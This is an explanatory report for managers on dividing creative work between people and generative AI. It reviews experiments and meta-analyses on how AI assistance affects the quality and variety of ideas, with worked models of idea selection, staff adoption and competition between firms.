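# Using generative AI in creative teams: which work people should keep, and what it does for quality, variety and skilled staff

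## The choice a manager faces, and how quality and variety are measured

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other content in response to a written instruction, called a prompt. Most of the systems researchers have studied are large language models, which produce text. Writers, designers, advertisers and product developers can now use generative AI at every stage of their work, from the first idea to the last edit. Managers of creative teams therefore have to decide which of that work people should keep.

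An agency team that owes a client twenty campaign ideas could divide the work with AI in several ways. The team could ask an AI system for ideas and write up the good ones itself. It could come up with the ideas and have AI draft them. It could write a long list and let AI pick the strongest twenty. Or it could have AI generate, select and draft the ideas, then read the result before it goes out. Each choice takes a different amount of staff time and may change how good the ideas are and how much they resemble one another.

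One influential answer comes from two university researchers, Kartik Hosanagar and Daehwan Ahn, in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024). Their advice has three parts:

- An organization that wants varied output should keep people substantially involved, or else deliberately train and prompt its AI systems for more variety.
- It should avoid giving people a passive role in the early creative tasks, because passivity there can lower both the quality of the work and the satisfaction of the workers.
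- It should fit the arrangement to each worker's baseline performance, meaning how well that person does the task without AI. Weaker performers get more support and stronger ones more creative control.

Read literally, the "or else" in the first part means a firm could leave nearly everything to AI and still protect variety, provided someone prompts for it. *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, an article for managers by Hosanagar and colleagues in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, also recommends varied prompts and several models, but it first recommends putting people "in the driver's seat for ideation".

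Hosanagar and Ahn limit the advice to work whose early and late stages a manager can separate, and they expect firms doing standardized work to care more about efficiency. Their evidence is an experiment in which 285 students wrote 1,000-word stories using ChatGPT 3.5, a far weaker model than those of December 2026. They expect the main conclusion to hold in advertising and product development, but say this still needs testing.

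### Stages and collaboration designs

Preproduction is the early part of creative work, which includes finding ideas (ideation) and planning or outlining. Production is the later part, which includes drafting, editing and finishing. A collaboration design is a rule for which stages people do, which stages AI does, and who decides. Hosanagar and Ahn compared three collaboration designs.

| Design | Their name for it | Ideas and outline | Draft and edit |
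|---|---|---|---|
| AI-led design | Human Confirmation | AI | AI |
| Human-led ideation | Human Creativity | Person | AI |
| Copilot design | Copilot | Person and AI together | Person and AI together |

The researchers enforced the designs strictly. They told participants in the AI-led design not to offer their own ideas at any stage, only to accept or reject what the AI produced. Few offices would work like that, but the strictness shows what happens when control over the early stages shifts and little else changes.

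The stages are harder to separate in agency work than in writing a short story. For advertising, Hosanagar and Ahn count the concept, the message and the visuals as preproduction, and the making and distribution of the finished ads as production. This puts a copywriter's headline in preproduction, even though a novelist's sentences belong to production. A manager who hears "let AI do the production" could reasonably think it includes the headline or that it doesn't.

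None of the three designs gives AI the job of screening, in which a team compares its ideas, discards most and commits to a few. A student with one story has little to screen, since the only decision is yes or no, but the job is demanding for an agency cutting sixty ideas to twenty. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes a separate experiment, modelled on a cartoon caption contest, in which AI generated the ideas, selected them or did both. That comparison is closer to the agency's full set of options.

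### How studies score quality

Most studies measure quality by asking people to rate the work. In Hosanagar and Ahn's experiment, two fellow participants and two people recruited from the university scored each story from 1 to 7 for overall quality, originality, interestingness, writing quality and coherence. Product researchers tend instead to ask whether people would buy the product. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) showed each of 400 product ideas, half from students and half from GPT-4, to about 20 college-age people. Answers ranged from "definitely would not purchase" (0) to "definitely would purchase" (1), and each idea's quality score was the average of its answers.

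The same researchers asked a different panel how novel each idea was. Novelty and purchase intent were almost unrelated (a correlation of about −0.08, not statistically distinguishable from zero). So a study that reports higher "quality" may have measured something unrelated to originality.

The choice of judges can matter even more. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 readers with postgraduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers compare pairs of short literary passages without knowing who wrote them. In each pair, a trained writer wrote one passage and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the other. When the models worked from a prompt alone, the trained readers preferred the human passage for writing quality by odds of nearly eight to one (0.13 to 1 for the AI passage).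 The general readers preferred the AI passage, by odds of 1.82 to 1.

The general readers' preference for AI was far too consistent across the group to be luck, even though they agreed with each other very little. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.08, against 0.41 for the trained readers. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) offers an explanation, based on 1,471 stories and 101 judges in five existing datasets. One cluster of readers, mostly non-experts, rewarded readability and rich surface detail. The other, mostly experts, rewarded the development of a theme, rhetorical variety and the movement of feeling through a story. On this account, two panels can disagree about a text without either being careless, and the manager should want the panel that resembles the customer. The split can also change. After Chakrabarty and colleagues gave ChatGPT further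 training on a single author's books, both trained and general readers preferred the AI passages, the general readers by a larger margin.

Advertisers can measure an ad's quality by counting clicks instead of asking a panel to rate it. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) used both measures. Participants made ads for a think tank's annual report with either another person or an AI agent built on GPT-4o. Then 1,168 members of the public rated the ads, and the researchers ran a sample of them on the social network X. The ads made with AI had better-rated text and worse-rated images, and they drew no more clicks than the ads made by two people. A manager who had looked only at the text ratings would have wrongly expected the AI ads to get more clicks.

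Ratings are somewhat related to how ads perform in the market. *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (2025), a companion paper by the same two researchers on the ads made with AI, found that ads whose text was rated one standard deviation higher drew 7.0% more clicks, and ads whose images were rated one standard deviation higher had a 3.9% lower cost per click. The text effect is small in absolute terms. Viewers clicked on these ads about 14 times per 10,000 showings, so a 7% increase is about one extra click per 10,000 showings, and not every click leads to a sale.

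### How studies score variety

Only a set of outputs can have variety. Collective diversity is how much outputs made by different people or teams differ from one another, and homogenization is a decrease in that diversity.

To measure this, researchers run each text through an embedding model, a program that converts text into a long list of numbers (its embedding) so that texts close in meaning get similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow from a common starting point. Semantic similarity, or closeness in meaning, is usually scored as the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when the texts have little in common. In Terwiesch and colleagues' set of product ideas, an adjustable book holder lies close to an adjustable laptop riser, since both are stands that make reading more comfortable, while a strap that fixes a water bottle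 to a backpack lies far from both.

Diversity is then 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs. Suppose three texts have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. The average is (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.6, so the diversity of the set is 0.4.

Some researchers compute similarity differently. Hosanagar and Ahn compared each story with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. Applied to the same three texts, that method gives a mean similarity of about 0.68 instead of 0.60. The task also affects the result. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) had GPT-4o write three-sentence plots in the manner of ten invented characters, and plots from different characters still had an average similarity of 0.83. They attribute this partly to the shared genre (adventures on another planet) and format.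 The students' product ideas in Terwiesch and colleagues' study averaged 0.22, but the task and embedding model were different, so the two figures don't show that the students were four times as inventive.

One can compare people and AI on the same task with the same measure. In *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, Azad and Baten (2026) divide the diversity of the AI's outputs by the diversity of unaided people's. If the three texts above came from an AI, and people given the same brief scored 0.5, the ratio would be 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. A ratio of 1 or more means that the AI's outputs are at least as varied as people's. Unaided people also produce some overlapping ideas. When Azad and Baten asked 95 people for smartphone slogans, they got 659, of which 650 were unique.

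Average similarity can also hide how the ideas in a set are grouped. The agency's twenty ideas make 190 pairs. If they were really ten versions each of two themes, with a similarity of 0.9 within a theme and 0.3 across themes, mean similarity would be 0.58 and diversity 0.42. That is slightly more diverse than the three texts in the example, yet the client would see only two ideas. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) separate three properties that the average combines: how many kinds of item a set holds, how evenly the items are spread across the kinds, and how far apart the kinds are. They tested 21 measures on collections in which only one of these properties changed at a time. The average over pairs is the most popular measure, but several others did better on all three properties. A result is therefore more trustworthy if it holds under different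 measures, as Terwiesch and colleagues' comparison of human and AI ideas did under two alternatives.

The more practical weakness is that the score can rise when only the wording changes. Embeddings pick up style as well as meaning, so a team that rewrites one idea in five tones of voice will get a somewhat higher diversity score than it should. To check how much this mattered, Terwiesch and colleagues had an AI reword all 400 product ideas, both human and AI-generated. Between 80% and 90% of the gap in diversity remained, so most of it came from the substance of the ideas.

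Measures based on embeddings and measures of shared wording can give different results. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) found no standard measure, so they committed in advance to eleven, seven based on embeddings and four on shared words and phrases. Their participants wrote short stories with or without GPT-5 mini. The AI's first full drafts were much alike on both kinds of measure. After people edited them, the AI-assisted stories were barely more alike in wording than the unaided ones, but most embedding measures still showed them as more alike. A manager who checked only for repeated phrases would have missed this remaining similarity.

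Work can also be alike in style but varied in meaning. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. The average distance in meaning was practically identical (0.825 for people and 0.824 for the models), but the average distance in style was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for the models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) reports that, in 61,565 programs people submitted to data-science contests, the code can grow more alike without the underlying strategies doing so. Whether similar style is a loss depends on the product, since it would badly hurt a literary magazine but hardly affect a list of product concepts.

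### One piece, one firm, one market

People use "originality" and "diversity" loosely, but a manager can have one without the other. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes growing evidence for a distinction between how creative a single product is and how much different people's products vary. For a business, it helps to divide that variety further, into variety within the firm and variety across its market.

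Raters judge the originality of a piece by looking at it alone. Terwiesch and colleagues asked how novel an idea seemed "relative to other products you have seen". A rater who has not seen the other submissions can honestly call an idea very novel even if forty other people submitted the same one.

The agency's client cares about variety within one firm's output, because it wants the twenty ideas it receives to offer a real choice. If five staff members each give the same brief to the same AI system, each may come back with a strong idea, but it may be the same idea.

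Variety across a market depends on how much each firm's campaigns differ from everyone else's. Two rival agencies could each present the same twenty ideas, even if those ideas vary widely. Azad and Baten designed their measure around this problem, reasoning that an idea loses value as others produce similar ones. In *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow*, Almirall and Tucci (2026) simulate competing firms and find that learning from a common source can improve what each firm makes now while using up the differences that later discoveries would draw on. The simulation contains no data on AI.

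Most researchers do not specify which of these sets their experiments represent. They typically give many strangers the same brief, keep them apart, and compare the texts within each condition. This most resembles a market of separate users, or a firm that collects ideas from staff who have not yet talked to each other. It is less like a team working together, where someone notices duplicate ideas and removes them. An agency can remove duplicates from its own list when it screens ideas, but it cannot remove overlap with its rivals because it never sees their lists.

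## Models of when a firm gains from varied ideas

A company that collects a hundred product ideas and launches one earns nothing from the other ninety-nine. It needs its best idea to be very good, and the average quality matters only as far as it affects the best. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes ideation as a search for outliers.

Terwiesch and colleagues compare an idea to a financial option. Since the firm can drop a bad idea, a terrible one does no more harm than a mediocre one. A firm can therefore improve its best idea by collecting more ideas, raising their average quality, or letting their quality vary more, though in most of management people try to reduce variance. AI may raise the number and average quality of ideas while making them more alike, so whether it improves the best idea depends on which effect is larger.

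### The expected best of several ideas

Suppose quality follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and measure it in standard deviations, so that ideas from people working without AI have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. A single idea then has an expected quality of 0. The best of two independent ideas has an expected quality of 0.56, the best of ten 1.54 and the best of fifty 2.25. Call this number m(n) for n ideas. For any mean and spread:

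expected best = mean + spread × m(n)

m(n) is the average of every possible quality x, weighted by the chance that one idea lands there and the other n − 1 fall below it. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives the exact integral for the best idea, n ∫ x Φ(x)^(n−1) φ(x) dx, where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the probability of falling below x. Adding more ideas brings diminishing returns. Going from ten ideas to fifty raises m(n) by 0.71, and going from fifty to 250 raises it by only about 0.57.

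Ideas from a common source may succeed or fail together. Let ρ be the correlation between the quality of any two ideas in the set. Each idea's quality then has a part that all the ideas share, with variance ρ, and a part of its own, with variance 1 − ρ, so the total variance is still 1. The shared part raises or lowers every idea equally. It can't make one idea in the set better than another, and over many projects it averages out to zero. Only the ideas' own parts compete, and their spread is √(1 − ρ). So:

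expected best = mean + √(1 − ρ) × m(n)

*Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Owen and Steck, 1962) gives the general relationship between the correlated and independent cases. The table applies the formula to AI-assisted ideas that are 0.3 better on average but have a correlation of 0.5.

| Ideas | Number | Mean | Correlation | Expected best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
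| Human | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.54 |
| AI-assisted | 10 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.39 |
| AI-assisted | 16 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.55 |
| AI-assisted | 50 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.89 |
| Human | 50 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 |

With ten ideas each, the AI-assisted set loses 0.45 to similarity, more than the 0.3 it gains from its better average. Sixteen AI-assisted ideas match ten independent human ones, and fifty do much better. Fifty independent human ideas would be better still, but they are expensive. Terwiesch and colleagues cite estimates of tens to hundreds of dollars per idea in a corporate setting, including meeting time, travel and overheads.

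Modest changes in the assumptions reverse the result for ten ideas. The AI-assisted set has the higher expected best if the correlation among its ideas is below about 0.35. Human ideas are also unlikely to be fully independent, since colleagues share a brief, a client and often similar training. If the human ideas had a correlation of only 0.2, their expected best would drop to 1.38, just below the AI-assisted figure.

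An expected value also doesn't show the risk that the ideas will fail together. If the AI-assisted ideas share a theme that turns out to be wrong for the market, all fifty will be worth less, and adding fifty more of the same kind won't save the project.

### Picking the best idea out of the pile

The formula assumes that the firm can recognize its best idea. Suppose the judges' scores have a correlation of only 0.5 with the ideas' true quality. That halves the spread term but doesn't change the mean. The firm's pick then has an expected quality of 0.77 from ten human ideas, 0.84 from ten AI-assisted ideas and 1.10 from fifty AI-assisted ideas. With ten ideas each, the AI-assisted set, which has the higher average, gives the better expected pick whenever the judges' correlation is below about 0.67. A firm that is bad at choosing should therefore care more about the average and less about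 variety.

Having more ideas may itself make it harder to choose well. De Freitas and colleagues warn that evaluators with too many ideas to read fall back on shortcuts that count against novelty, and that fluent AI prose can inflate an idea's score. They suggest putting all ideas into a common format before scoring, and using language-model ratings alongside past expert ratings to decide which ideas need a careful human read. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue from a similar model that extra ideas must arrive before the team screens them.

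### Similar texts and correlated quality

The correlation in the formula is between the quality of ideas, which embeddings don't measure. Ideas with very similar meanings could still include some hits and some failures.

Terwiesch and colleagues' data suggest that ideas can be similar in content without being similar in quality. When GPT-4 worked without example ideas, its product ideas had an average similarity of 0.41, against 0.22 for the students'. Yet GPT-4's ideas varied in quality about as much as the students' did, and GPT-4 produced 35 of the 40 ideas with the highest purchase intent. If the quality of GPT-4's ideas had been correlated at 0.5, with the same total variance as the students', the spread within its set would have been about 71% of theirs. Noise in the ratings could be hiding part of such a gap, but the data show no evidence that similarity kept GPT-4 from producing its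 best ideas.

The students' ideas that were least like any of GPT-4's tended to score lower on purchase intent. The areas GPT-4 missed were therefore less promising on average, although they could still contain an exceptional idea.

Bunching can help or harm, depending on whether the best ideas are obvious. In the model of *Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (2026), an AI system generates each idea by picking the one with the highest total of two scores. One score is the idea's association with the task, which is the same every time, and the other is random. More information about the task gives the association more weight, so the ideas bunch together. For a fixed number of attempts, this lowers the expected value of the best idea if the more valuable ideas are less obvious, and raises it if the obvious ideas are also the best. An agency looking for a surprising campaign therefore has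 more to lose from bunching than an agency that needs a sound one.

These models leave out the value an idea can have as raw material for another idea. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East gives the example of Slack, which began as an internal communication tool for the team making a video game that was later abandoned.

### How variety changes as staff adopt AI

In most firms some staff use AI and others don't. Let x be the share who do, and pick two pieces of work at random from a large group. The chance that both come from people working without AI is (1 − x)², the chance that both come from AI users is x², and the chance of one from each is 2x(1 − x). Collective diversity is the average difference between two such pieces, so:

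diversity = (1 − x)² × H + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × B

H is the diversity of the unaided work, A is the diversity of the AI-assisted work, and B is the average dissimilarity between a piece from one group and a piece from the other. The identity comes from *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's experiment with five open-weight models, diversity sometimes peaked at partial adoption.

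Take H = 0.50, A = 0.30 and B = 0.55.

| Share of staff using AI | Collective diversity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| A quarter | 0.51 |
| Half | 0.475 |
| Three quarters | 0.41 |
| All | 0.30 |

Diversity rises slightly at first because the early users add a different kind of work to the pool. The rise occurs only when B is larger than H. In this example, diversity peaks when one person in six uses AI and returns to its starting level when one in three does. After that, each new user mostly adds more of what the pool already has. The first half of the staff to adopt AI lowers diversity by 0.025, and the second half lowers it by a further 0.175.

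Average quality, by contrast, changes linearly with adoption, so if AI-assisted work is better, each new user raises the average by the same amount. The trade-off therefore gets steadily worse as adoption spreads. This can make a pilot misleading. A manager who gives AI to a quarter of the staff could see better work and no loss of variety, then lose variety after extending it to everyone.

Individual staff have little reason to limit their use of AI, because a writer who uses it gets a better story while the loss of variety affects the whole pool of stories. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East calls this a social dilemma, and De Freitas and colleagues liken the same pattern across an industry to the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a resource they share. A manager can counter it within a firm, for instance by asking some staff to work without AI or with a different system,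 but nobody has that authority over a whole market.

### Whether competition restores variety

Competition may create some variety on its own. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, points out that producers who make the same thing as everyone else have to share the demand for it, which gives them a reason to use AI differently from one another.

In Raghavan's model, each producer uses AI to make one item. Each type of item has a known value, and in the simplest version, producers who make the same type split its value equally. A producer can adjust the prompt or settings to change how often the AI tool yields each type, but can't change the tool's ranking of the types from most to least likely.

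Suppose two producers use the same tool, which can make a type worth 3 or a type worth 2. A producer with no rival would always make the type worth 3. If both did that, each would earn 1.5. If each instead makes the type worth 3 with probability p, that type brings an expected 3 × (1 − p/2), because the rival also makes it with probability p, which halves its value. The type worth 2 brings an expected 2 × (1 − (1 − p)/2). The two are equal at p = 4/5, where each producer earns an expected 1.8 and neither can gain by changing.

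The two would earn more, 1.9 each, if both used p = 3/5. But against a rival at 3/5, the type worth 3 brings in 2.1 and the type worth 2 only 1.6, so each moves back towards the more valuable type. Competition thus raises their combined earnings from 3.0 to 3.6, short of the 3.8 they could reach with p = 3/5.

Raghavan proves this holds generally. More rivals, or a heavier penalty for similarity, lead to more variety, but never more than is best for the market as a whole. Competing producers always create at least half of the greatest possible total value.

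Switching to a different tool can help more than changing the setting on the same one. If one of the two producers had a tool that ranked the type worth 2 first, the producers could make different types and earn 3 and 2. Raghavan also shows that a tool that is worse on its own can win more users once there are enough competitors.

To test this, Raghavan had six small open-weight language models play Scattergories, a word game in which players try to give an answer, such as a fish beginning with S, that nobody else gives. Playing alone, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Phi-3.5 only 68%. With more players, Phi-3.5 did better because it could draw on more answers that were both valid and different. Rewording the prompt changed a model's ranking of answers much less than switching models did. This casts doubt on whether prompting alone, which Hosanagar and Ahn offer as an alternative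 to human involvement, would set a firm apart from rivals using the same system. Raghavan accepts that long, strategic prompts might do more than the ones in the test.

The players in these games were simulated, and the model assumes that producers know what each type is worth and how crowded it is. An agency can't see what its rivals are about to present, so it may learn of an overlap only after it has lost money. Competition between firms also doesn't prevent duplicate ideas within a firm. A manager could create a similar pressure by rewarding staff for good ideas that no colleague submitted. Jo and Raghavan have since run experiments on how people respond to incentives when they write with AI.

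### Where variety is worth little

All of these arguments depend on the firm gaining from an exceptional idea or losing from a duplicate, which usually doesn't happen in standardized work such as product listings or routine notices. Once a piece is good enough, making it brilliant adds little, so average quality, the failure rate and the cost matter more. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes how the video game company Ubisoft uses an AI tool called Ghostwriter to draft short lines for minor characters. Scriptwriters still define the characters, then select and edit the lines.

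Variety also doesn't matter for a one-off deliverable if the firm makes only one version. There is nothing to select from, so m(1) is 0 and the expected best is the mean. A designer who makes only one draft of an office party invitation can take the better average and ignore the correlation. If a firm instead chooses one advertisement from sixty drafts, the variety among them still affects how good the chosen one will be.

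When a client wants strict brand consistency, it is paying partly for similarity. Twenty banners for one campaign should look as if they belong together, and a bank's help pages should all sound like the same bank, though the content of the banners and pages may still need to vary.

Similarity between firms or individuals is also harmless as long as their outputs don't compete. In Raghavan's example, teachers use AI to write problem sets. Two schools can set nearly the same homework without harm, unless one teacher posts the solutions online and the other's students find them.

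## Experiments comparing creative work with and without AI

Researchers have given people the same creative task with and without AI to measure how much AI raises average quality and how much it makes ideas alike. Most of these experiments used models far weaker than those of December 2026, so the early results are more useful as history than as a guide to current tools.

### Early experiments with stories, toys and a deck of cards

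In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third worked unaided, another third could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Then 600 other people rated six stories each without knowing which writers had been offered AI.

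Access to five ideas raised the stories' novelty by 8.1% and their usefulness by 9.0%. "Usefulness" meant that a story suited its audience and could become a published book. Access to only one idea raised novelty by 5.4% and usefulness by 3.7%. These averages include the 18 writers, out of 100 with access, who never asked for an idea, so the effect on actual users was probably larger. Readers also found the five-idea stories better written and more enjoyable, but no funnier. The writers seem not to have noticed the improvement, since their ratings of their own stories did not differ between the groups.

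Before starting, each writer took a short creativity test, listing ten words as different from one another as possible. High scorers wrote well-rated stories with or without AI. When low scorers had five AI ideas available, the novelty of their stories rose by 10.7% and readers' ratings of the writing rose by up to 26.6%, which brought them level with the high scorers. This fits Hosanagar and Ahn's advice to give weaker performers more support, although a word test is only a rough guide to how well someone writes stories unaided.

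The AI-assisted stories were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser scored each story's similarity to the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one AI idea raised the score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The unaided stories' scores spanned only 8.1 points, so each rise was about a tenth of that range. The writers were probably anchoring, which means staying close to the first suggestion they saw. Stories by writers with access to AI were about 5% closer to a GPT-4 idea than unaided stories were.

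Each writer produced only one story, so the experiment can't show whether AI narrows each person's thinking or leads different people to the same ideas. For *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) collected many ideas from each of 33 participants. Participants spent half the session with ChatGPT 3.5 and half with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards by Brian Eno and Peter Schmidt with suggestions such as "Turn it upside down". The tasks included making a stuffed toy more fun to play with and imagining what would happen if gravity became very weak.

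Each person's ideas were no more alike with ChatGPT than with the cards, but different people's ideas overlapped more. ChatGPT users also produced more ideas, of more kinds and in more detail, and felt less responsible for them. The study had 33 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the results suggest that staff may miss the overlap because they see only their own longer, more detailed lists, while a manager would have to compare several lists to notice it.

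Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) found a more extreme case in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*. They reanalysed experiments by Lee and Chung in which people brainstormed with or without ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. According to Penn Today, Lee and Chung had found that ChatGPT users had more original and useful ideas than people working unaided or with a search engine.

Across five experiments, ideas were significantly less varied with ChatGPT in 37 of 45 statistical comparisons. In one task, participants invented a toy from a brick and a fan. *New in Nature*, published by the Mack Institute, the Wharton research centre where two of the three researchers work, reports that 94% of the ChatGPT users' ideas shared concepts with others. Nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The unaided ideas were all unique.

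The toy task is a striking example but may not be typical. A brick and a fan suggest only a few obvious toys. Each participant also submitted just one idea, so many may have stopped at ChatGPT's first good answer.

### Pooled results on quality and variety

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into one estimate. The estimate is usually Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. Cohen's d is the same measure without the correction.

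*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 19 studies on the narrower question of whether using AI makes different people's output more alike. The estimate of that effect's size comes from the conference version of their work, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026).

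| Comparison | Source | Results pooled | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity of people with AI, against people without | Holzner and colleagues | 21 | 0.27 higher |
| Creativity of AI alone, against people without AI | Holzner and colleagues | 100 | 0.05 lower (not significant) |
| Variety among people with AI, against people without | Holzner and colleagues | 6 | 0.86 lower |
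| Similarity among people with AI, against people without | De Rooij and Biskjaer | 61 | 0.33 higher |

Apart from the 0.86, these effects are modest. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.27 means a randomly chosen AI-assisted piece scores higher than a randomly chosen unaided one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

The two estimates of lost variety are far apart, and the smaller one, from De Rooij and Biskjaer, deserves more trust. Holzner and colleagues had only six results from four studies. Two of those results came from Doshi and Hauser's experiment, and the estimate falls to 0.66 without one outlier. De Rooij and Biskjaer had ten times as many results and found no sign that selective publication explained the effect.

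An agency might see more narrowing than the average of 0.33. De Rooij and Biskjaer found a stronger effect when the task set limits on the answer than when it was open-ended. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, gives improving public transport as an example of a task with limits and listing uses for a paperclip as an example of an open-ended one. A client's brief is closer to the public transport task.

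De Rooij and Biskjaer also found that work published outside the laboratory, such as essays and artworks, became slightly less varied after AI tools spread. In some experiments, people who had used AI kept producing more similar ideas on later tasks without it. Both findings rest on few studies.

Holzner and colleagues found that laypeople gained 0.65 from AI help, while participants from universities and businesses had no detectable gain. They also found that people gained more from GPT-3.5 (0.59) than from the stronger GPT-4 (0.09, not significant). These two patterns come largely from the same experiments, because six of the seven results on laypeople are from Lee and Chung's experiments, all of which used GPT-3.5. The patterns therefore don't show whether the participants, the model or the task made the difference.

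A firm's best idea can be worse even when the average idea improves by 0.27. Under the formula for the expected best of ten ideas, similarity would cancel that gain once the correlation between the ideas' quality reached about 0.32. The pooled experiments don't give that correlation.

### Whether AI does better without a person

Sinan Aral, who co-ran the advertising experiment with GPT-4o, said in Fast Company Middle East's *The creative risk of letting AI do all the work* that adding AI improved on people working alone in about 85% of the studies his group had seen. But most of the time, he said, "it's better to just let the AI do it alone".

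Aral was not recommending automation, which he argued would leave firms with less skill and variety in the long run. But if the 85% is right, it's a serious objection to keeping people involved for the sake of quality. The article cites no studies for the figure. It can't come from the advertising experiment, because Ju and Aral compared human–AI teams with teams of two people.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Most of these experiments did not use generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23).

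Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. As of October 2026, the results were similar to the earlier ones. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without outliers.

Aral is right that AI usually helps people and that the combination often performs worse than one partner could alone. But the findings don't establish his 85% figure. The researchers compared the pair with the better of the two, which is sometimes the person, so an average shortfall of 0.35 doesn't show how often AI alone won. About 85% of the results in the 2024 meta-analysis came from decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options, but it is unclear whether Aral had that number in mind.

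Creative work may also be an exception. Only about a tenth of the results in the 2024 analysis came from tasks in which people create something. On those tasks, a person and AI working together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (0.19), but that could be chance. On decision tasks they did worse (−0.27), and the difference between the two kinds of task was too large to be chance.

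The 2024 analysis also suggests when a person helps. Where people alone did better than AI alone, the two together beat people alone by 0.46. Where AI alone did better, the two together fell 0.54 short of it. In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, AI with 73% and the two together with 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, AI was again 73% accurate, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

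For creative work, then, much depends on how current AI compares with the people who would supervise it. The published experiments put the two about level:

- Holzner and colleagues found almost no difference, but a single paper supplied 52 of their 100 results, and a statistical correction for missing studies moves the estimate to 0.36 in AI's favour.
- *Has AI Surpassed Humans in Creative Idea Generation?* covers 17 studies and reports a small advantage for AI that could be chance.
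- In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI also performed similarly on creation tasks.

Most of this evidence is about older models, but some results hint at what happens as AI gets stronger. In Holzner and colleagues' data, GPT-4 working alone outscored people by 0.50, yet people who used GPT-4 did only 0.09 better than people without it. The two figures come from different sets of studies, but they are consistent with people holding back a tool that was better than they were. Holzner and colleagues also report that Lee and Chung's experiments found no significant gain from adding human input to ChatGPT's own output. If models keep improving, Aral's remark will probably become truer of the quality of individual pieces.

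That wouldn't settle the question for a firm that needs variety, but it does mean that a firm running its own trial should include a group in which AI works alone. Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the 2026 analysis had one. Without such a group, a manager can learn that AI helps the staff but not whether the staff improve on what AI produces alone. Pairs in that analysis also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but only experiments that assign stages to each can properly test this pattern.

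### AI ideas in a group that is already converging

AI can also increase variety, as Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025) found in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*. They studied 844 volunteers, many of them readers of a newsletter for creative professionals. Participants ranked a set of example ideas, then thought of their own creative use for an everyday object, such as a tyre or a shoe. In the control condition, the examples were the six most recent ideas from earlier participants. In the other conditions, ChatGPT 3.5 had written a few or many of the examples, and the researchers labelled these as AI only some of the time.

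People who saw many AI examples produced a more varied set of ideas than the control group. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference, the effect was 0.31 when the examples were labeled and 0.26 when they weren't. Seeing only a few AI examples had little or no effect. A GPT-3 model trained on human ratings scored the ideas as no more original in any condition.

The comparison groups probably explain the difference. Doshi and Hauser's unaided writers saw nobody else's ideas, so their stories had no common starting point, whereas GPT-4 gave the aided writers one. Ashkinaze and colleagues' control participants saw one another's ideas, which became more alike over each chain of 20 answers. The AI examples seem to have interrupted this. Participants also saw the AI ideas mixed in with human ones and still had to come up with their own, whereas someone who asks ChatGPT for an answer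 can keep it. The task was also open-ended, and de Rooij and Biskjaer found less narrowing on tasks of that kind.

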